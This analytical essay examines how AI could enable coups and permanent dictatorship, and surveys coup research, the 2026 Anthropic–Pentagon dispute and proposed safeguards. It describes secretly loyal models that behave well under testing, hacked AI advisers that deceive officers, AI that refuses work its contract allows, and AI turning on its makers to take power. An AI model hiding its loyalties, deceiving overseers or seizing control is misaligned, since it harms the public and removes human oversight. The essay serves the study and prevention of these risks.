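A leader might get AI that openly obeys him. In one example, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because it fears a rival. As commander-in-chief, the head of state has a respectable reason to insist that the robots follow his orders. The makers train them to obey both him and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Some of the robots might then obey an illegal order.

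An AI might also appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly working for someone else, most likely a leader of the company that made it. Researchers have already built simple models with hidden aims, but these are fairly easy to catch, and many employees would probably notice an attempt to build a secret loyalty into a major product. The danger would grow if AI took over developing new models, because few people would then see what was going into them. Outside inspectors might also have much weaker AI than the company they were inspecting.

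Finally, a few people might have far better AI than everyone else. Forethought estimates that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, a company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of it by 2030, each working five times as many hours as a person. Executives or senior officials could demand early access to new models without the usual restrictions. They might use these models to hack an army's robots, find loopholes in a constitution or plan an election campaign.

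Loyal AI is dangerous mainly once armies and governments use it widely, and armies have usually been slow to adopt new technology. Exclusive access to a much better AI adviser could matter sooner, because a politician could use it against opponents while every soldier was still human. But the politician would still have to persuade or outmanoeuvre those people, and nobody knows how much better an AI could be at that than a clever human adviser.

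### What presidents, officers and company heads lack

A head of state would need the fewest additional steps to seize power, because he already commands the armed forces and can often claim emergency powers. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes military coups from a slower process in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. But a head of state can't build or inspect the AI himself, so he has to trust the people who can. If he used a company's AI to overthrow the constitution, it might follow the company's instructions instead of his.

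A group of officers has weapons and knows how the army works. But it has no legal right to rule and might not control the rest of the army. It would probably also have to buy its AI from the same companies as everyone else.

A company's leaders would have the best AI first and understand it better than any customer. But they have no army, and the police could arrest them or cut off the electricity to their data centres. To seize power, they would need either an army that used their AI or weapons of their own. Forethought imagines a company that builds a huge robot industry and then orders it to make thousands of tiny drones, which seize the capital. A company could hardly build such an industry in secret, because factories and their suppliers take years to expand. But a company that already had a large, legal robot business might quickly turn some of its robots into weapons, and a coup would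 require far fewer than a war.

The president seems the most likely of these to succeed, because he already has more of what he would need than the others do. Military coups have also become less common in recent decades, while worry about elected leaders removing the limits on their own power has grown. The head of a single national AI project might be just as dangerous, since he or she would have both a company's technical control and the government's authority and money.

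### What research on coups suggests

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups* (2011) lists 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Plotters rarely defeat the whole army. Some have succeeded with a few battalions, because the other units stayed in their barracks.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with people who took part in coups in Ghana, Naunihal Singh argues that during a coup most officers care more about avoiding a civil war, and about not ending up on the losing side, than about who governs. Each officer therefore tries to do what he expects the others to do. Plotters seize the radio station early to announce that they have already won, because if enough officers believe this, they will go along with the coup and it will succeed.

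Spain came close to a coup in February 1981, when about 200 civil guards held its parliament at gunpoint and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Other commanders waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos telephoned them and then appeared on television in uniform to condemn the coup. After that, few officers could expect it to succeed, and it collapsed by the next day.

AI could help plotters control these expectations. In one Forethought scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has already succeeded. This resembles seizing a radio station, but it would be more convincing because each officer would hear the news privately from a trusted source. A commander could still phone a colleague to check, as the Spanish king did.

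Replacing the soldiers with robots would change more, since robots would not wait to see which side was winning before acting. Suppose a plot needs ten units, and each human commander has an independent one-in-three chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 98 per cent. If a single AI model with the same one-in-three chance of refusing controls all ten units, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that none refuses is about two in three. But if its makers trained the model well, all ten would refuse, making it a better safeguard than the commanders.

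An army could reduce this risk by using several different models. Rulers have long done something similar with people, by setting up guards or police forces outside the regular army. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that such forces make coups less likely to succeed, although creating one can provoke the army into attempting a coup. Robot forces loyal to different people might also fight each other, whereas human officers often back down to avoid killing their colleagues.

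Research on coups supports the claim that a small force can be enough to seize power. It gives less support to the idea that a partly automated army would be easy to take over, because human officers would still watch one another. The usual obstacles to a coup would mostly disappear only if machines could do nearly all the fighting.

### What could still stop a takeover

Several companies with similar AI could inspect each other's models and warn the government if a competitor's AI behaved suspiciously. Forethought worries that this protection won't last, because training costs are rising and an intelligence explosion could put one company far ahead. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a widely used test of scientific knowledge. Competition restrains a company more than it restrains a president, who can turn to another company if one refuses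 him.

Courts and legislatures can declare an order illegal, but they rely on other people to enforce their decisions. The South Korean parliament's vote worked because the army obeyed it. If the machines enforcing the law obeyed only the president, a court would have no way to enforce a ruling against him or her. Courts and legislatures would be most useful early on, while they could still decide which AI the government bought and whom it obeyed.

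A would-be ruler would also depend on many technicians. AI needs electricity, repairs and new chips, and some of the parts come from other countries. This dependence is a serious obstacle for as long as people do most of that work. It is less of an obstacle to a quick coup, because a data centre can run for weeks without new chips, and the staff who might switch it off may not find out in time.

AI developers could train their systems to refuse unlawful orders. Nobody can bribe an AI with a promotion or threaten it with prison, so it might refuse more reliably than a frightened soldier. But the people who control a model can retrain it or lie to it. A robot trained to refuse unlawful orders might still storm parliament if it were told that terrorists had taken over the building.

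The plotters would also have to worry about their own AI, because they would be giving it weapons and removing the people who might control it. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a version of the Forethought report posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues that this would make it very easy for an AI with harmful aims to take power instead. That risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but someone sure of the AI's loyalty would go ahead.

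### Who controls military AI in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought over whether a company may limit what the military does with its AI. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions in its contract because it feared the military might use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed on its own terms for classified work, which it said also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans.

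Anthropic challenged both decisions in court. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court ruled in August that one was unconstitutional retaliation against the company for speaking out. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one.

The court's majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the court found it enough that the company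 had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

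Each side is worried about a real danger. A company that can decide what an army's AI will refuse to do has some power over that army, and the company's leaders might abuse it. But an army whose AI never refuses anything is dangerous in the hands of a president who wants to stay in office illegally. Forethought hoped that contracts would restrain governments, since a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The dispute shows that this protection is weak, because a government can blacklist the supplier and buy from another.

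Companies face few binding rules about how they control their most powerful models. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking;
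- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

The auditor and the board committee could make it harder for a chief executive to misuse a model in secret. But the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. All four measures apply to companies, so they would not restrain a president.

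The government also has a voluntary scheme, ordered by Trump in June, for examining the most advanced models before their release. It has kept the rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In September a group of organisations asked the government to publish them. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see them while it is writing its own law. The scheme could expose a company that was hiding a powerful model, but if only the president's officials know how it works, it also gives them knowledge that other politicians lack.

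### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends sharing access to powerful AI. Most people could have an AI that gives good political or strategic advice, so that no party had a much better adviser than its opponents. AI with hacking skills would go first to the people who protect important computers. Only a few government bodies would have AI that designs weapons, and they would watch one another. Wider access makes theft and misuse more likely, but the risk of a coup is highest when only one person or office has access.

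Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties in an AI model. They would need to examine its inner workings and training data as well as talk to it, because a secretly loyal model would try to behave well in tests. A company could also divide development between several teams and have more than one person review each change. These precautions would have to apply to the chief executive too. They would slow the company down, so a company in a close race would be tempted to drop them.

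Developers could put rules against helping with a coup into a model specification, the document that describes how they want a model to behave. The model would follow the law and refuse to help anyone create hidden loyalties or bypass security. Someone would still have to decide what the law means when a president and a court disagree. If every AI obeyed a committee on such questions, the committee could seize power. Forethought has no complete answer to this problem, but suggests testing the rules beforehand on a very large number of strange and disputed cases.

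The proposals for armies are closer to existing practice. Different officers could command different groups of robots, or large operations could require several people's approval. The army could buy AI from more than one developer and keep an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. A stricter rule would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. Under that rule, a president in Yoon's position would still have had to send people rather than robots to parliament.

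A leader determined to seize power might remove all these safeguards first. Davidson and his co-authors reply that many people who would take power if it were easy would never begin a long struggle for it, and that others would notice a leader dismantling the rules. This is a good reply in peacetime, but in a war or a severe crisis, a leader could say that the safeguards were helping the enemy, and many people would believe it.

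### Dominance abroad and power at home

Competition with other countries creates crises, when safeguards are hardest to keep. A US government that feared China might merge the country's leading AI companies into one secret project to prevent theft and pool their chips. It might also rush robot soldiers into service. Both steps could help the country stay ahead, but they would give fewer people more power. Forethought therefore opposes merging the companies unless other dangers make it necessary, and would want Congress, the courts and perhaps allied governments to oversee any merged project.

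Conquest would also give the leader forces he could use at home. Julius Caesar's legions conquered Gaul for Rome and then followed him against the Roman government in 49 BC. The rule of thumb for an occupation is 20 police for every 1,000 people. At that ratio, controlling everyone outside the United States would take about 38 million robots working around the clock, and whoever commanded them could easily occupy Washington.

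Seizing power at home could in turn make dominance abroad more likely. A small group that had taken over the government could withhold American technology from other countries to outgrow them, even if companies and voters objected. Because the group would have shown that it was willing to break the law for power, other countries would also have more reason to expect an attack, and so to strike first.

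Other states might fear a company almost as much as a government. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the world's best players at the board game Go, as part of American state power. If the head of an American AI company seized power in Washington, Beijing would probably not think it could safely ignore the seizure as a private crime.

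A country could also lose its lead because of a coup. Researchers might leave or refuse to work, and allies might stop supplying the machines that make advanced chips. These losses would be severe if the coup came while AI still depended on those people and machines. A group that waited until AI could replace them would risk much less.

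## Whether one state's rule could be made permanent

A government that dominated the world would still have to keep its position, and dominant governments have lost power in many ways. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Strikes and mass protests brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979. In Portugal, officers tired of colonial wars overthrew a 40-year-old dictatorship in 1974. Britain gave up most of its empire after 1945 because two world wars had emptied its treasury, its colonies were getting harder to hold, and fewer Britons believed it had a right to them.

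### How long dictatorships last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by its rules about who can lead and who influences policy, so one regime can have several leaders. The median regime lasted 14 years, while military governments and those built around one man typically lasted eight. Monarchies were the least likely to fall, with about a 2 per cent chance in any year, compared with about 13 per cent for military governments.

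Even a 2 per cent yearly risk of losing power is far too high for permanent rule. If that risk stayed constant, a regime would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century and about two chances in a billion of lasting a thousand years. For a 50 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in 1,400.

Assuming a constant risk of collapse gives only a rough guide, because some regimes are much sturdier than average. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* draws on a record of more than 2,000 regimes since the French Revolution. Oman's sultanate has lasted for centuries, while Bolivia has had 43 changes of regime since 1825. Regimes in poor or slow-growing countries are more likely to break down.

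Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the autocratic regimes that fell after 1945 gave way to another autocracy. A country could therefore stay unfree for much longer than any one group stayed in power. But the next group may want something quite different, so locking in particular values requires the same regime to survive.

Among regimes that fell, invasions, coups, uprisings and rebel victories ended more than 80 per cent of those ruled by one man and more than 60 per cent of those run by a dominant party. A state that had disarmed its rivals and replaced its soldiers with obedient machines would have little to fear from these. Its rulers could still end the regime themselves, for example by holding an election they might lose.

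Many rulers would be afraid to give up power. Among leaders of one-man regimes who lost power, 69 per cent faced exile, prison or death. A dictator who could make his rule permanent might do so simply to stay alive.

### Caplan on heirs and foreign examples

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the main weakness of totalitarian states, which try to remake their citizens and control nearly every part of life, is the people at the top. Hitler was removed only by military defeat, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors were less willing to kill. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. After 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he lost control of, and the Soviet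 Union broke up in 1991.

Caplan rejects the usual explanation that Communist systems failed because they didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the Soviet leadership could have prevented the collapse by considering only hard-liners for the top job. That is probably too simple, since a stagnant economy was one reason the leadership wanted a younger man. But he is right that misery alone doesn't bring down a government that is willing to shoot its opponents.

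In his view, new leaders softened mainly because they could see other countries. Senior officials travelled more than anyone else and could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would fall behind. Eventually its neighbours might be able to overthrow it at little risk. So a totalitarian state has to choose between exposing its future leaders to foreign examples and growing weak.

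A totalitarian world government would have no successful neighbours to make its officials doubt the system, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it last, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous changes. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

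He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. The estimate rises to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number doesn't fall. He admits these figures are guesses, but they imply that he gave a single world state at most about a one-in-five chance.

Caplan did not expect AI to produce that state. Bostrom had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others, but Caplan thought modern communications made it very unlikely that a country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. He expected any world government to begin democratically but feared that it might later decay. If AI did give one state a lasting lead, his argument about stability would still apply, and the danger would arise much sooner than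 he imagined.

### Loyal heirs and ageless rulers

A regime might try to solve the problem of succession biologically. Caplan notes that political attitudes are partly inherited, and suggests that a regime could use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the ruling party. A more ambitious regime could engineer loyal children and raise them in state orphanages. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* (Bet On It), he calls genetic engineering "a pillar of totalitarianism" in a government's hands but a fantastic opportunity if parents control it, because they would want many different things for their children.

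Genetic tests would be a poor way to find hidden sceptics. If a polygenic score correlated at 0.3 with a tendency to doubt authority, and the party barred the higher-scoring half of its candidates, about a fifth of the most sceptical 1 per cent would still get in. A single reformer at the top can be enough to change a regime. Breeding conformists might eventually work better, but as with embryo selection for intelligence, the state would have to wait decades for the children to grow up.

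Longer life could help a ruler stay in power more directly. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed healthy. In September 2025, a microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150.

Most dictators lose power through something other than old age. In the data that Geddes and colleagues used, even monarchs had about a 5 per cent chance each year of losing power for reasons other than natural death or foreign invasion. At that rate, half of a group of monarchs who did not age would lose power in about 14 years. Life extension would matter most to a ruler who had already made himself almost impossible to overthrow, as Stalin and Mao had.

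### AI surveillance and its limits

Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, because a government can keep a country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. East Germany's experience supports him. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, and well over 100,000 informers. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the regime fell that year after Moscow refused to send troops and East German officials decided not to shoot.

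AI makes watching people much cheaper. If a small language model can read 750,000 words for 10 cents, reading 10,000 words a day from each of China's 1.4 billion people would cost about $700 million a year. China spends hundreds of times that on domestic security. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to the Chinese government, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media.

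Some evidence suggests that AI already helps prevent protests. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Governments bought more of the technology after protests. Good weather normally leads to more protests, but this effect was smaller in places that had already bought facial recognition.

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used a system that combines information from cameras, phones and checkpoints. According to leaked Chinese documents, it flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention.

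The system can't have had good evidence against all those people, and false alarms are a general problem in searching for rare enemies. In a country of a billion adults with 100,000 plotters, a program that judged 99 per cent of people correctly would flag 99,000 plotters and about 10 million innocent people. A government willing to lock up millions of innocent people could tolerate that error rate, but it would make many new enemies. A more careful government would need human investigators to check the names, and they would have far too many to check.

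Surveillance also doesn't stop people from acting when enough of them are angry. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions. The police used phone data to trace many of them afterwards, but the government lifted most restrictions within weeks. In Syria in 2024, Bashar al-Assad's feared secret police could not save him when his army stopped fighting, and his government collapsed in less than two weeks.

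Caplan's skepticism about surveillance now looks weaker than it did in 2008, because AI could watch officials as closely as it watches the public. He imagined brain scans that would expose party members' secret doubts. A program that had read everything a candidate wrote for 30 years might expose some of them too, though it would miss anyone who had been careful from the start. Whoever controlled the program would also have great power over the party and might betray it.

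### The argument for almost permanent lock-in

AI would help a regime most if it made human successors unnecessary. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve and pursue detailed goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their claim is about what a powerful institution could do if it wanted to, not how likely that is.

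The argument begins with AI's ability to preserve goals. Human institutions drift partly because each generation has to learn their purposes again from books and teachers. A computer can copy an AI exactly, including whatever determines its goals. Besides writing a constitution, a regime's founders could therefore train an AI to understand what they wanted, save it, and have officials consult it whenever a dispute arose. If officials restarted it from the same saved state each time, its outlook would not change, even after a thousand years of disputes.

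Stored data decays, so the regime would keep several copies and compare them regularly. Where one copy differed from the others, the computer would correct it to match the majority. Suppose an AI is stored as a trillion bits, and any bit in any copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between monthly checks. Over a million years, three copies would let through about 36 million errors and five copies about 120. With seven copies, the chance of even one error would be about one in 2,400. This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, but a hacker or a fault in the checking program could change every copy at once.

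The regime would then need to enforce its goals. AI systems could run the army, police, courts and factories, and because they would not age, they would not need successors. If one began to behave oddly, others could shut it down and replace it with a fresh copy. This would solve Caplan's problem, since no reformer like Gorbachev would take office.

Finally, the regime must have no outside rival. If it had disarmed or absorbed every other state, it could refuse any change that threatened its rule without worrying that a more flexible competitor would defeat it. Natural disasters would still be a threat, but it could keep copies of its AI and factories in many places, eventually including other planets.

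Whether a state could use AI to make its rule permanent depends on solving alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Without a solution, the AI might preserve the wrong goals, or turn on its makers once it controlled the army. The resulting regime could still be permanent, but its founders would not be in charge. A cautious government might therefore keep people in charge, but ageing, succession and changes of mind would then make its rule less secure.

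The argument also weakens if machines can't replace everyone. A regime that still needed engineers to repair its computers would have to keep them loyal, and they could slowly change what the regime did. If a strong rival survived, the regime would have to keep improving its AI to compete, and the AI's goals could change with each new version. If several founders shared power, they would first have to agree on what to make permanent, and they might refuse to commit to anything until they trusted one another.

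### Doubts about a million-year regime

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could shape the very distant future. He described his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later gave a much fuller argument, but several difficulties remain.

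A goal can be ambiguous even if it is preserved exactly. Founders might tell their AI to protect "the nation" without deciding whether this included emigrants' grandchildren or digital copies of citizens. A saved AI adviser would give the same answer every time someone asked in the same way. That would keep policy stable, but the founders might not have agreed with the answer.

A saved AI adviser would be less reliable in new situations. One saved in 2040 would know nothing about the technology of 2400, so someone would have to explain it before asking for a ruling, and could influence the answer by how they explained it. Today's AI models also store facts and values in the same weights, so engineers would need a way to teach the adviser new facts without changing its values. A regime could avoid some of these problems by banning new technology, as Caplan suggests, but new diseases and changes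 in the climate would still create situations the adviser knew nothing about.

The AI systems might also come into conflict. Two ministries could use copies of the same AI, give them different information, and get opposite conclusions about what the founders wanted. People with access to the saved copies might secretly retrain them. As with robot armies, identical systems could all make the same mistake, and different ones might act against each other.

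Permanent rule would be even harder to maintain if the regime spread into space. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. A distant colony would have to make its own decisions, and if its AI drifted from the original goals, the home government might not find out for years.

A large enough disaster could destroy the power stations and chip factories that keep the system running. Backups might let the regime recover if a machine that could read them survived. A rebellion could also succeed while the machines were down.

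The reliability of an institution like this is the hardest thing to judge, because nobody has ever run one. Modern electronic computers are less than a century old. Error correction shows that data can last, but it is little help in estimating the chance of political failure. If causes nobody had thought of gave the regime a one-in-1,000 chance of ending each year, then however well it stored its goals, it would have an even chance of falling within about 700 years, which is a very long time for the people living under it but far short of a million years.

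The argument gives good reason to think that AI could remove the usual reasons dictatorships end, but much weaker reason to expect one to last any particular length of time. A cruel regime that lasted 500 years would be a catastrophe, and it would need only a small part of what Finnveden and his colleagues describe.

### Must a single world authority be bad?

A world authority could also protect people. Bostrom valued a singleton partly because it could stop arms races. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he added that someone might invent a weapon so cheap and destructive that a few people could wreck civilisation with it. Stopping them could require far closer policing than any country has now and an authority that could make every country cooperate. He was describing what a world with such a weapon might need, and he recognised that the same powers could support a tyranny.

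In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one. His chapter recommends keeping many separate governments. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that if a democratic world government failed, there would be no free countries left to help anyone recover.

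In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project's governing board could control AI systems far more powerful than any state. The board would then decide whether to hand power back. A company is the least likely to get this far, because its government could take it over first.

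They think this possibility strengthens the case for several democracies running the project together under a temporary agreement. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. The members would renegotiate the agreement after a set number of years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and by then they would have AI to help them design a better one. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and believable promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

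MacAskill and Hadshar would fix each country's share of the votes in advance, because otherwise a country could win control by creating digital citizens. A country with a tenth of the population could reach 64 per cent by doubling its numbers four times while the others stayed the same. But MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that fixed shares would become unfair if populations later changed for ordinary reasons.

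Their most debatable proposal is to leave authoritarian countries out of the government. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. They also argue that representing a hundred million people instead of one ruler adds far more moral diversity than going on to represent the other billions. That is true if each increase is measured as a multiple, but it would be little comfort to the billions left out. Their governments would also have the strongest reason to sabotage the project.

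The project might be strong enough to ignore the temporary agreement's deadline when it came, just as a leading state might be strong enough to break its promises to its rivals. The members would therefore need a safeguard from the start, such as AI trained to stop obeying the board after the agreed date.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people are in danger both when nobody restrains violence and when one authority controls all of it. As a safeguard against both, he prefers a union whose members bind one another, so that none can easily attack the rest and the centre can't easily dominate them. His main example is the United States before 1861, where the states shared a weak central government, kept their own militias and didn't behave like rival countries.

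That union ended in a civil war over slavery, so mutual restraint can fail badly. The restraint also protected slavery for more than 70 years, because the slave states could block changes they disliked. A world union built on the same principle might give several members the power to shut down its military AI and require most of them to approve any use of force. This would make it much harder for one state to take over, but members could use the same veto to protect an injustice.
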